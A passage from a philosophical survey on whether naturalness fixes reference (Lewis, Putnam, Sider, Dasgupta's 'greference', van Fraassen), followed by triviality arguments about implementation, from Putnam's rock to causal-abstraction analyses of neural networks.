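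### Whether cats and shoes are natural enough

Even if no rival interpretation used numbers as referents, Lewis would still need everyday properties to be definable in terms of physics. Williams admits he has no idea what such a definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. He considers three ways to do without these definitions while keeping the idea that some referents are better than others.

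We could allow perfectly natural properties at larger scales, wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities, as in geology and biology. The definition of "cat" could then be short, and adding layers beneath the quarks would not change it. But biology doesn't help define "shoe" any more than physics does. It is also hard to decide which properties qualify. If biological ones do, psychological ones might too, and perhaps even reference, which the theory was meant to explain.

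Another option is to take "more natural than" as basic and not define it by length at all. After all, we are much surer that green is more natural than grue than we are of any definition of green. The difficulty is that interpretations assign referents to many words at once, and comparisons between single properties may not add up to a comparison between whole interpretations. Williams imagines three interpretations of a language with three predicates:

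| Predicate | Most natural referent | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so none of them is best overall. We could add up the scores if we had numerical lengths, but not if we have only a ranking.

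Williams's remaining proposal is to measure the length of definitions in the interpreter's own language. For an English-speaking interpreter, "cat" is a one-word definition, and "permuted partner of a cat" is a longer one. This brings back something like Davidson's interpreter, who has to start from a language of their own. But the choice of English over Mandarin looks arbitrary. English speakers can also use "that" to pick out almost anything, including a permuted property, which would make its definition one word long. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the theory would tend to assign the English colour to the French word. And the proposal gives no sensible guidance about creatures in surroundings for which English has no words.

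Williams argues that whether an arbitrary list of favoured referents is acceptable depends on what reference is supposed to explain. If only the truth conditions of whole sentences explain anything, choosing among equivalent assignments by an arbitrary standard does little harm. Someone who agrees with Devitt that the woman strokes Nana partly because her word refers to cats has more reason to object, because an arbitrary list is unlikely to explain what people do.

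### Logical words

So far naturalness has applied only to properties and classes, while "not", "and" and "something" have kept their ordinary meanings. Lewis objected when Putnam held the meanings of logical words fixed in this way, but Lewis's own constraint doesn't explain how they got those meanings either. Theodore Sider extends naturalness to logical words. He asks what ensures that "everything" means everything, rather than having a meaning that works normally in every sentence we have used so far but bizarrely in new ones. He answers that the ordinary meaning matches the structure of reality better.

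A critic could reply that our dispositions, once idealised, cover the new sentences too. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud therefore constructs rival interpretations that agree with the ordinary one about every sentence in the language, used or unused. He treats the meaning of "something" as a rule that takes a property and returns a claim. Given the property of being a cat, it returns the claim that there is at least one cat. Suppose there is a property that no expression in our language, however complex, can express. A twisted rule could work normally for every other property but return the claim that monkeys fly for this one. No sentence of ours ever applies "something" to that property, so every sentence keeps its truth condition. Because every name and ordinary predicate also keeps its referent, the naturalness of predicates cannot count against the twisted interpretation.

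This much indeterminacy may be tolerable, since the twisted "something" supports exactly the same inferences between our sentences as the ordinary one. Sud's other result is harder to dismiss because it affects ordinary predicates. He takes a predicate that could not apply to anything (some philosophers think "unicorn" is one) and reinterprets it as standing for a perfectly natural property that nothing in the actual world could have. He also reinterprets the logical words so that every sentence keeps its truth condition. The new referent is at least as natural as the old one, so the naturalness of predicates alone gives no reason to prefer the correct interpretation.

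Both results need assumptions about what our language cannot express, which Sud defends by imagining speakers with a poorer vocabulary than ours. If we grant these assumptions, the obvious remedy is to count the length of the rules for logical words too. The twisted rule for "something" adds an exception to the ordinary rule, but it is longer only if we start from the ordinary "something", just as green is simpler than grue only if we start from the right colour words. Williams includes ordinary logical words in the language in which Lewis measures definitions, and notes that they then attract reference as strongly as mass and charge do. Lewis's appeal to physics does not justify including them, since physicists discover properties but merely use the word "something", as everyone does. A defender of reference magnetism therefore has good reason to follow Sider, though this requires a more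 ambitious metaphysics than Lewis's.

### What Lewis believed

Lewis's papers of 1983 and 1984 seem to endorse reference magnetism outright. On this view, the correct interpretation of a language makes its speakers' total theory true as far as naturalness allows. Most readers have taken the papers that way, but Schwarz denies that Lewis held the view.

Schwarz's main argument is that this view conflicts with nearly everything else Lewis wrote about language. Lewis explained the meanings of sentences by conventions, and conventions by what speakers believe and expect of one another. A theory based only on accepted sentences and natural referents leaves out these conventions, beliefs and expectations. It also does badly with small languages. Schwarz imagines a community with just three sentences, for reporting rain, snow and sunshine. These people could communicate well, though their total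 theory would contain far too little to determine what the sentences mean. Lewis also warns in both of his papers that Putnam has posed the problem in the wrong terms. In the 1983 paper he complains that Putnam considers "the language of the encyclopedia" and forgets "the language of the pub".

Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride defend the traditional reading with evidence from Lewis's letters. In 1988 Lewis wrote to Peter Forrest that he hoped fit could decide among the interpretations left once naturalness had excluded the worst, and that fit is "something like making ideal theory come true". In 2001 he wrote that fairly determinate content, of thought or language, "requires reference magnetism". Janssen-Lauret and MacBride see no conflict with his earlier work, because conventions had given him truth conditions only for whole sentences, and he still needed an account of what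 words refer to.

Schwarz answers that the letters, like the papers, show Lewis replying to Putnam on Putnam's terms. He also argues that the proposed combination is a different theory. The whole purpose of naturalness in the reply to Putnam was to make it possible for accepted sentences to be false, and it can't do that if conventions fix the truth conditions of sentences and naturalness only chooses among the remaining assignments to words. He concedes that the strongest evidence against him is a footnote in "Many, but Almost One" (1993), where Lewis wrote that some things are by nature better candidates for us to refer to or think about, and cited "Putnam's Paradox" in support.

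Weatherson takes a position between the two. He thinks naturalness changed Lewis's theory of meaning in 1983, but only by changing Lewis's theory of what it is reasonable to believe. On this reading, the slogan that meaning is use plus naturalness is a useful rule of thumb that fails in extreme cases such as the Pythagorean worlds.

All the parties agree that from 1983 Lewis thought naturalness constrains the content of thought, and through thought the meanings of words. The 1993 footnote and the 2001 letter also make it hard to deny that he accepted reference magnetism in some form. The evidence that he accepted global descriptivism as his own account of language is much weaker, given his warnings and his continued reliance on conventions. It remains uncertain whether he wanted naturalness to constrain the meanings of words directly as well as through thought.

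### Words or thoughts

The question matters beyond the interpretation of Lewis, because the two versions have different consequences. If naturalness acts directly on words, a word could mean something that none of its users intend. Schwarz imagines introducing "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members alone form a far more natural class, so the word might come to stand for only them without anybody knowing. Lewis could say that a clear definition outweighs naturalness, as it presumably does for "grue". But how much a definition counts against naturalness depends on a vague weighting, and it is odd that speakers who agree on what they mean should need their definition to outweigh anything.

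If naturalness applies to thoughts, speakers' intentions come first and this difficulty disappears. Naturalness then helps to exclude the interpretation on which Ann believes and hopes that everything out of her sight is dreadful, though Schwarz observes that other principles of charity do much of the excluding. For example, we can reject an interpretation on which someone wants a saucer of mud for its own sake because people don't normally want that. Naturalness gives little reason to reject it, since mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup.

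This version, however, doesn't settle what individual words refer to. If the contents of thoughts are sets of possible worlds, the convention linking thoughts to sentences allows "cat" to refer to cherries, however natural those contents are. To rule this out, we need either thoughts that are about cats in a more fine-grained way than sets of worlds allow, or a further preference for natural referents, which would only break ties between assignments that give sentences the same truth conditions. Schwarz finds this tie-breaker coherent but pointless, because he thinks word meanings are only devices for working out the truth conditions of sentences. But it has an obvious point for anyone who thinks that "cat" really does refer to cats and not to cherries.

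The two versions may also need different kinds of naturalness. For thoughts, the relevant properties are those we can reasonably project from observed cases to unobserved ones. Weatherson argues that these are not always the properties that physicists or metaphysicians would single out. We easily generalise about colours, which are not especially fundamental, but it is not obviously reasonable to generalise about electrons before we know that they form a natural kind. If he is right, the content of ordinary thought depends on which conclusions our evidence supports, not on a definition of green in terms of quarks. The facts about what our evidence supports must then favour green over grue independently of our habits of interpretation.

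## Whether anything makes one reference relation the correct one

In a draft of January 2026, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta grants, for the sake of argument, Lewis's view that use and naturalness together fix what our words refer to, whatever anyone says about it. He therefore doesn't need Putnam's reply that a constraint on reference is just more theory. He points out that our words also stand in other relations to the world, and asks what makes reference the one that matters.

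### Greference

We get one such relation by replacing naturalness in Lewis's recipe with graturalness, a gerrymandered rival that ranks grue above green and ranks other properties just as perversely. Dasgupta calls the resulting relation "greference". A word grefers to whatever has the best balance of graturalness and fit with how we use the word.

To see how the two relations differ, say that a thing flalks if it flies and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it walks and nobody examines it before then. Suppose that graturalness ranks flalking above flying. The table uses the same kind of invented score as before, the number of true sentences out of 100, minus half the average definition length. Definition length now depends on which ranking we start from.

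| | True sentences | Length by naturalness | Score for reference | Length by graturalness | Score for greference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fly" applies to what flies | 95 | 4 | **93** | 40 | 75 |
| "Fly" applies to what flalks | 90 | 40 | 70 | 4 | **88** |

"Fly" therefore refers to flying things and grefers to flalking things. If "pig" applies to pigs under both relations, "Some pigs fly" is false by reference but true by greference, because many walking pigs are not examined before the date.

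None of this makes reference indeterminate. In *Radical parochialism about reference*, Gamester and Williams (2022) distinguish two conclusions philosophers have drawn from the abundance of interpretations. One is that there is no fact about what a name refers to. The other, radical parochialism, accepts that "Boris Johnson" definitely refers to Boris Johnson, but holds that we theorise with this relation merely because of our own habits. On this view, we could have used a relation that pairs his name with a toothbrush and lost nothing.

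Their rival relations leave the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged. Greference changes even truth values, so it matters which relation we use when we try to believe only what is true. Dasgupta's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Use and naturalness together determine what our words refer to.
2. Use and graturalness together determine, just as definitely, what our words grefer to.
3. Some sentences, perhaps including "Some pigs fly", are false by reference and true by greference.
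4. According to realists, inquirers should aim at truth by reference, and not merely because of human habits or tastes.
5. Something must therefore privilege reference over greference.
6. Any ordinary fact that realists cite as the source of this privilege has a gerrymandered counterpart that favours greference in the same way.
7. So only a normative fact, a fact about what we should do, could privilege reference, and it could not reduce to facts of any other kind.

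### The regress

The argument depends mostly on premise 6. A realist might say that reference connects our words with natural properties, but greference connects them with gratural ones. If the realist adds that naturalness is itself a natural property, graturalness is itself a gratural one. In a 2018 argument about the value of natural properties in general, Dasgupta had already objected to this move: "we are in the middle of trying to explain why naturalness matters" (quoted by Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*). Appeals to causes or laws fail in the same way, since we can define gerrymandered versions of those too. Every further fact has a counterpart, so adding facts never settles which relation is correct.

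A normative fact is supposed to stop the regress because the question was what we should aim at. The claim that we should aim at truth by reference answers that question directly, whereas the claim that reference is more natural answers it only if we should care about naturalness.

Dasgupta concludes that the same argument defeats Putnam's internal realism. Putnam tied truth to ideal justification, but there are rival standards of justification too. Sider imagines a society of counter-inductivists, who become more confident with each black raven they see that the next one will not be black. Their predictions keep failing, and each failure makes them surer that the method will work next time. A theory that is hopeless by our standards could be ideal by theirs, so an internal realist has to explain why truth is tied to our kind of justification rather than theirs.

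The internal realist might answer that we can't step outside our own standards to justify them. That is reasonable, but a metaphysical realist can give the same answer about reference, and Putnam didn't accept it from them.

### How plentiful relations have to be

A realist could try to reject premise 2 by denying that graturalness exists. Many philosophers think that real properties are sparse, so not every definition picks one out. D. M. Armstrong, for example, held that only some predicates correspond to universals, the genuine features that different things can share.

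This doesn't help much. Andrews observes that someone who counts only a few properties as universals still has to explain why theories should use those properties. The argument also doesn't require graturalness to be a metaphysically substantial entity. The definition of "flalks" is intelligible, and anyone who understands it can work out whether a pig flalks. The definition of "grefers", which replaces one ranking with another, is intelligible too. A sparse theory of properties may be correct about what exists, but we can still use these definitions. At this point, the argument requires only that we can describe a rival to reference, and the definition of "grefers" describes one.

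### Changing the subject

Another response is to ask why anyone should care about greference. Sider discusses one such reply, which he developed from informal remarks by Jonathan Schaffer. Suppose we ask why scientists should aim to discover laws, and someone answers that there is another relation, "gought", such that scientists gought to aim at gerrymandered generalisations instead. According to this reply, the answer is irrelevant because it changes the subject from what scientists ought to do.

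Sider thinks that every reply to Dasgupta must eventually say something like this, but that it is too early to say it here. The existence of a rival can make a claim look arbitrary. One example is the dispute over whether an appletini, a drink made with apple liqueur and served in a V-shaped glass, is a martini. Research into English might show that it is, but the matter still wouldn't be objective, because we could easily have used "martini" more strictly without any loss.

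We could also have used "lithium" differently. Suppose there is a single atom of lithium on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" apply to all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but whether there is lithium on Mars is an objective matter. Sider explains this by saying that lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. On his account, a sentence fails to be objective only if some other meaning would change its truth value, would let its words play the same role in the language, and is as natural as the actual one.

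Suppose that being obliged to aim at something consists in standing in a certain relation to it, and that a correct account of this relation mentions natural properties. Sider doesn't claim to have the full account. Perhaps we should look for simple generalisations in natural terms because many of them are true in our world. An account of the counterpart relation, gought, would mention gratural properties instead, so gought would be far less natural and could not threaten the objectivity of what we ought to do. The realist can then explain the obligation by saying what it consists in, without treating it as irreducible.

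Sider was answering the 2018 argument, but his reply also applies to reference. He expects Dasgupta to respond that our obligations may be objective but are not gobjective, where gobjectivity is defined in terms of graturalness. At this point Sider does think that the subject has changed. He admits that Dasgupta will not be convinced, but says that a realist only needs a position from which the argument "can reasonably be resisted".

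This is a fair standard for a defence, and roughly the one Lewis used when he held on to his conviction that a consistent theory can be false. The corresponding conviction here would be that we should expect the next emerald to be green and not grue, and Dasgupta shares it. In 2018 he disputed only that its source lies outside us, and people are less certain of that than they are about emeralds. So the realist's position is consistent but has less support from common sense than Lewis's had.

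### Prediction, explanation and reasons

One reference relation might instead be correct because of what it explains. Devitt argued that reference matters because it helps to explain what people do, and that rival relations explain nothing. Gamester and Williams use permuted reference schemes to show that whether he is right depends on what we want from talk of reference.

If we want only to predict behaviour, a permuted reference relation works as well as the ordinary one. Suppose Sally intends to trip Sue. A theorist could instead credit her with an intention about the object that the permutation pairs with Sue, and describe tripping in a matching way. The theorist would predict the same event, Sue's fall. Ordinary physics has similar rivals. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that we could define a region's shadow-mass as the mass of whatever occupied it exactly five minutes earlier. If we defined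 shadow-force and the other quantities the same way, the laws would have the same form as the ordinary ones, and we could use them to build bridges. We would still think that shadow-physics misses something, because we also want physics to describe the basic structure of the world.

If some theories are objectively simpler than others, and simpler theories explain more, then reference explains behaviour better than its permuted rivals, which need longer definitions. Explanation could then single out reference even though prediction can't. If simplicity is only a matter of what we find convenient, reference loses this advantage.

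The third purpose they consider is giving a person's reasons. If Sally eats a sandwich because she believes it is delicious, what she believes counts in favour of eating it. Under the twisted scheme, she believes that some other object is the permuted partner of a delicious thing. That belief is true in exactly the same possible worlds, but its content is no reason to eat a sandwich. If reasons are this fine-grained, a theory that gives people's reasons has to use reference.

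Dasgupta could introduce a counterpart to each of these purposes. Greference may not explain behaviour, but it "gexplains" it and gives us people's "greasons". Gamester and Williams anticipate the question of why we should care about explanation itself, and answer that finding out what explains what is part of why they construct theories. Purposes have to end somewhere, or there would be an infinite regress. But they concede that we can still evaluate the purposes people end with. For example, someone who cared about lengths in feet for their own sake, and thought that people who used metres were missing something, would be fetishizing a unit.

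So there can be a real explanatory difference between reference and greference, and Devitt can fairly appeal to it. The further claim that this is the difference we ought to care about is normative. Dasgupta's conclusion requires that claim to be irreducibly normative, but this doesn't follow, because Sider's proposal would reduce it if his account of obligation could be completed.

### Interests and brute values

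Greference seems to have a more practical defect. A farmer who accepts "Some pigs fly" because it is true by greference, and puts a roof on the sty to keep his pigs in, has wasted his money, because the pigs that make the sentence true by greference walk. It is natural to think that interests like the farmer's in keeping his pigs are enough to privilege reference over greference.

The same problem arises for interests. The farmer's desires have contents because of what they refer to, so they also have "gcontents" because of what they grefer to. He wants to keep his money, but he also "gwants" something else. If we say he should act on what he wants rather than what he gwants, we assume that reference is privileged over greference, which his interests were supposed to explain.

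Andrews raises a related objection to Dasgupta. In 2018 Dasgupta required an explanation of why natural properties are valuable, and favoured the view that they are simply the properties we prefer to use. Andrews asks why our preferences should guide our theories. He remarks that being preferred doesn't make a property valuable "any more than calling someone 'Goodman' makes them virtuous". If every value needs an explanation, so does the value of following our preferences.

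The charge succeeds against anyone who demands an explanation for every value and then stops at preferences. It is weaker against someone who offers preferences as a replacement for objective value. The farmer's interests can move him without his believing that they ought to count. They explain why he aims at truth by reference, but they don't imply that people with other interests would be making a mistake. A philosopher who is content with that can reject premise 4 and no longer has any privilege to explain.

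Andrews recommends that those who want to keep the premise give up the demand for explanation. On his view, it is a brute fact that natural properties are intrinsically valuable for theorising. He considers James Dreier's objection that anyone who declares a fact unexplained should also say why it needs no explanation. He answers that if something is valuable in itself, nothing outside it could explain its value.

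Applied to reference, this becomes normative primitivism, the view that it is a basic fact that we should aim at truth by reference. Primitivism accepts Dasgupta's conclusion and keeps realism, but anyone with Lewis's ambitions would have to give up a lot to accept it. Lewis wanted the physical facts about Karl to determine what Karl means. Under primitivism they may still do so, but they would no longer determine why it matters that Karl means one thing rather than another.

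It is also unclear whether primitivism stops the regress. If there is a basic fact that we ought to aim at truth, a critic can describe people who are guided by what they gought to do, and ask what is wrong with them. The primitivist will reply that gought is not a kind of ought and has no bearing on how to act. But the parallel reply, that graturalness is not a kind of naturalness, did not help the believer in naturalness. Dasgupta needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. The best one available is that settling what we ought to do leaves no further question about what to do, whereas it always makes sense to ask whether to use natural properties. That is plausible when "ought" has its ordinary role in our deliberations, but much less plausible if an irreducible normative fact is one more feature of the world, which we could discover and then wonder whether to heed.

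### Reference for those who speak the language

Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox: Metaphysical Realism Revamped and Evaded*, thinks the puzzle comes from looking at words and things from outside and asking which relation between them deserves attention, as everyone discussed so far has done. Putnam told his audience to take a model and match its objects with the pieces of the world. Such a matching exists, but that doesn't mean we can single one out. Similarly, there are many ways to assign coordinates to a perfectly symmetrical sphere, but we can't choose one, because nothing distinguishes the point we would call the North Pole. To single out an interpretation of our own language, we have to be able to describe the things it assigns to our words. If we can do that, we can also say which interpretations are wrong, such as any that doesn't assign cats to "cat".

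His example is a language whose only nonlogical word is "water", with the theory that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If there are only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, the theory is false. Putnam can make it true only by treating "water" as a sound from an unknown language. We already knew, without model theory, that anthropologists who had only recordings of a distant tribe could not settle what its words refer to.

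For someone who speaks English, "'Cat' denotes cats" is what van Fraassen calls a pragmatic tautology. It isn't a necessary truth, since English might have developed so that "cat" denoted gnats. But a speaker who counts "cat" as one of their words can't coherently deny it, just as nobody can coherently assert "It is snowing in Peking and I do not believe that it is". Likewise, a speaker can't intelligibly worry that some green things lie outside the extension of "green".

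He thinks it seems intelligible because it resembles a real question. Piet, who speaks Dutch and is learning English, asks "Is 'cat' een woord voor katten?" and has to investigate to find the answer. Translated into English, his question becomes "Is 'cat' a word for cats?", and his English informant Jane can only say yes. Piet might know enough English to see that the answer must be yes without knowing which animals the word denotes.

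Van Fraassen thinks Lewis's question about how a whole language gets its reference also comes from taking the outside view. He argues that if a theory explains how new words come into use at every stage, nothing about the language as a whole is left to explain. This is true of a complete theory, but such a theory would have to explain how the earliest words came into use without older ones to rely on. That explanation might well involve causes and similarities among things, and so provide what Devitt and Lewis were looking for.

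None of this contradicts Dasgupta. He agrees that "cat" refers to cats, and the point about the sphere doesn't apply to his rival relation, because we can describe that relation. He asks why reference should matter more than greference, and no pragmatic tautology mentions greference.

Van Fraassen's approach still narrows the question. For a speaker of English, aiming at truth when considering "Some pigs fly" amounts to accepting the sentence only if some pigs fly. We don't first choose a relation between words and things and then aim at truth by that relation. The sentence is true by greference because some pigs flalk, which we can already say in English and accept. Someone who aims at truth by greference knows no fact about pigs that we don't. They use "fly" where we would use "flalk", so the remaining dispute is over which of these words to think with.

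That remaining question is a real problem, and it arises again in van Fraassen's own remarks on value. He considers the view that what is good is what meets our standards, where "our" shifts with the speaker, so the Romans could have truly said the same thing. We think the Romans were blind to the wrong of slavery and that we may be similarly blind about something else, but on this view it is hard to say what we would be getting wrong. Van Fraassen admits the difficulty and compares it with those he finds in talk of reference. Someone who suspects that our concepts divide the world badly faces the same difficulty. They can say in English that green things are green, but that does not address the suspicion.

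## Functional descriptions of minds and networks

Logic allows a predicate such as "flalks", which applies to anything that flies or walks. We can group the states of a brain or a computer just as freely. Functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain is whatever state plays a certain role in producing behaviour. If any collection of physical conditions, however little they have in common, can count as a state, then almost any system has states that play almost any role. The same problem arises for researchers who want to know which algorithm a neural network runs.

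### Which words a functional definition keeps

In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), Lewis applied his method for defining theoretical terms to words for mental states. The theory is everyday psychology, the commonplaces about how mental states arise from what happens to us, lead to one another and make us act. Its new terms are the mental words, and its old terms include words for stimuli, behaviour and causation.

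A drastically shortened theory might be that injury causes pain, pain causes distress, and distress causes wincing. Its Ramsey sentence, with variables in place of the mental terms, is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,(\text{injury causes } x \;\wedge\; x \text{ causes } y \;\wedge\; y \text{ causes wincing})$$

Pain is whatever occupies the place of $x$. If neuroscientists find that a pattern of neural firing occupies that place in humans, then pain in humans is that pattern, though pain may be something else in another species.

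Suppose we replace "causes" with a variable too:

$$\exists R\,\exists x\,\exists y\,(R(\text{injury}, x) \;\wedge\; R(x, y) \;\wedge\; R(y, \text{wincing}))$$

This sentence is true whatever injury and wincing are like, because we can pick any two things as $x$ and $y$ and let $R$ consist of the three pairs we need. If we keep "causes" but replace "injury" and "wincing", the sentence requires only a causal chain of four events, such as four dominoes falling in turn. The definition therefore needs fixed meanings for its inputs, its outputs and "causes". "Causes" matters most because it applies to the hidden states as well as to what we can observe, much as "part of" did in Ketland's discussion of observational terms.

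Even with all three words fixed, this toy theory is easy to satisfy. Two successive events in a single nerve between the injury and the wince would satisfy it. Lewis relied on the full body of commonplaces to narrow down the candidates, and he later appealed to naturalness to exclude gerrymandered ones.

### The structure of experience

Some recent theories of consciousness fix the reference of fewer words. Researchers describe experience with mathematical spaces. In one such space, each point is a colour experience and the distance between two points measures how different the colours look. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that Newman's objection threatens this work. Researchers usually take the claim that experience has a certain structure to require that the structure's elements be properties of experience and that the specified relation exist. By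 Newman's theorem, the claim is then true whenever experience has the right number of properties.

For human colour vision, we can explain which relation we mean, because we know what it is for two shades to look alike. Kleiner thinks we can't do this for animals or machines, with which we share no language for experience. The main example is integrated information theory, whose algorithm takes a mathematical description of any physical system and computes what is supposed to be the structure of the system's experience. The theory doesn't specify which features of experience the relations in this structure correspond to, so if Newman's objection applies, the result is only a claim about how many such features there are.

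Kleiner's remedy is to require that each relation match a higher-order property of experience, such as the felt similarity of two shades. The test for a match uses automorphisms, which are ways of exchanging the elements of a structure that leave its relations unchanged. Suppose a middle shade is similar to each of two outer shades, which are not similar to each other. Exchanging the outer shades preserves this relation, but exchanging the middle shade with an outer one does not. The higher-order property must persist through changes in experience that preserve the relation and disappear in changes that do not.

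Kleiner admits that automorphisms do not always identify a structure. If we order three sounds by loudness, no exchange of the sounds preserves the order. The same is true of any other ordering of them, so we can't use automorphisms to distinguish the order of loudness from an arbitrary one.

The remedy also works only if some conditions on experiences don't count as higher-order properties. If every condition counts, we can choose the condition that the experiences' elements stand in the relation we specified, and it passes the test automatically. Kleiner offers the remedy as a challenge to Chalmers's view that a construction of this kind always needs something beyond logic. But "property of experience" isn't a logical term, and limiting it to genuine properties is the kind of restriction that Newman's critics placed on relations. Kleiner partly concedes this by suggesting that the remedy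 may belong with attempts to separate real relations from merely defined ones.

### Putnam's rock

In the 1960s Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states of an abstract computing machine. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that such descriptions are empty. A finite automaton is a list of states with rules for which state follows which, sometimes depending on an input. On a simple view, a physical system implements an automaton if we can match physical states with the automaton's states so that the transitions agree. Putnam argued that, on this view, every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton.

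Take an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that we watch for four minutes.

1. The rock is an open system, so light, heat and gravity from outside constantly affect it. Putnam argues that its total physical state therefore never repeats exactly.
2. Let $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ be the sets of total states that the rock passes through in the first, second, third and fourth minutes. No total state belongs to two of these sets.
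3. Define the rock's being in A as its being in $r_1$ or $r_3$, and its being in B as its being in $r_2$ or $r_4$.
4. In successive minutes the rock is in A, B, A and B, as the automaton requires.
5. Given the outside influences, the laws of physics determine how the rock gets from each total state to the next. Putnam therefore counts its being in A as causing it to go into B.
6. Nothing here depends on the choice of rock, automaton or length of time.

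For an automaton with inputs and outputs, we can't choose what counts as an input or output so freely. Putnam concluded that any system implements every automaton that would produce its behaviour. A functional description would then add nothing to a description of behaviour, much as a Ramsey sentence that keeps only observational terms adds little to the observations.

The result threatens the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, which Campero, Shiller and colleagues call computational functionalism in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). If running some algorithm without inputs were enough for consciousness, the result would imply that a rock is conscious. Campero and colleagues also point out that we ordinarily think two different brands of computer can run the same sorting algorithm, and that this judgement presupposes some non-trivial account of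 implementation.

### Counterfactuals and separate parts

Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that an automaton's rules cover what would happen as well as what does happen, so a system in A must go into B however it got into A. Putnam defined A and B from the total states the rock actually passed through. If the rock had been slightly warmer at the start, its total state might have belonged to neither A nor B, and the definitions would imply nothing about what came next.

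Chalmers found that this requirement isn't enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever else happens, and a dial, which stays where we set it. For each dial setting, we can match the clock's successive states with one run of an automaton, using different settings for runs that begin in different states. The transitions are reliable, so a clock with a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

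He therefore also required separate components. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, one for each component, and each component must correspond to a distinct part of the physical system. Ten components that can each be on or off have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Starting from any of these, the ten parts must affect one another in a way that produces the right next combination. A rock or a clock with a dial almost certainly has no ten parts that would do this.

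The reply is convincing about rocks, but it depends on restricting what counts as a component. If we could define components as freely as Putnam defined A and B, they might be just as easy to find.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Neural networks are a good place to study this question because researchers can record and change any internal state. A network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron holds a number, its activation, which the network computes from the activations in earlier layers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, analyse implementation in terms of causal abstraction. An algorithm abstracts a network if we can translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

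The main example is a psychology task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs show the same relation, which may be sameness or difference. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. If both pairs match, or neither does, the answer is yes.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network for this task. If the left pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, two of its neurons have the activations

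$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The two activations are equal exactly when the left pair matches, so together these neurons are a candidate for the algorithm's variable "left pair matches". An interchange intervention tests the candidate:

1. Run the network on a base input in which the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't. The answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input in which the left pair doesn't match, and record the two activations.
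3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the two activations with the recorded ones.

If we change "left pair matches" to false in the algorithm, neither pair matches and the answer becomes yes. The network should also switch to yes. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which it gives the algorithm's answer.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Suppose the left relation depends on the sum of two activations, $u + v$, and the right relation on their difference, $u - v$. Changing $u$ alone would affect both. If $u = 3$ and $v = 1$ on the base input, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. To replace the sum with the source input's value of 10 while keeping the difference at 2, we have to set $u = 6$ and $v = 4$.

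An alignment map does this systematically. It is an invertible function from a layer's activations to an equal number of new variables, here from $(u, v)$ to $(u + v,\, u - v)$. We apply the map, exchange one of the new variables, and apply the inverse to recover the activations. This map is linear, meaning that it only multiplies activations by constants and adds the results. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained on the pairs task could not match groups of neurons with the algorithm's variables, but that rotating the space of activations, which is also a linear operation, made the match possible. Chalmers's demand for distinct physical parts, taken literally, would exclude this algorithm, although there is good evidence that the network runs it.

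### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every invertible map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
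- In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations leads the rest of the network to give that answer.
- The network is large enough to have a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption about different inputs holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, when its weights are random real numbers.

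The proof constructs a map for each layer that contains one of the algorithm's variables.

1. With countably many inputs, and interventions that only copy values from other runs, only countably many patterns of activations arise in the layer before we intervene on it.
2. There are uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore choose a map under which each new variable, taken singly, has a different value for every one of those patterns. Each new variable is then a complete record of what has happened so far, and we can look up in a table what value the algorithm's variable should have.
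3. An interchange intervention combines new variables from different runs. For each combination that does not occur without intervention, the algorithm determines an answer.
4. Uncountably many patterns of activations lead to that answer, because a small enough change to one such pattern leaves the answer the same. Let the inverse map send the combination to one of these patterns that we haven't used yet.
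5. When there is no intervention, the network's answer is right because it does the task.

For example, suppose one new variable has the value 0.37, from a run in which the left pair didn't match, and another has the value 0.82, from a run in which the right pair didn't match. The algorithm answers yes for this combination, so the inverse map sends (0.37, 0.82) to a pattern of activations that makes the network answer yes, and any such pattern will do.

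The map is as gerrymandered as Putnam's definition of A, but it meets Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals, because the network gives the right answer under every interchange intervention. Each of the algorithm's variables also has its own component, if we count the new variables as components. These new variables are not physically separate, because each depends on the activations of the whole layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

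### What the maps could learn

An alignment map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the networks match the algorithms under intervention. They measured accuracy on examples held out of training. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which have exact inverses.

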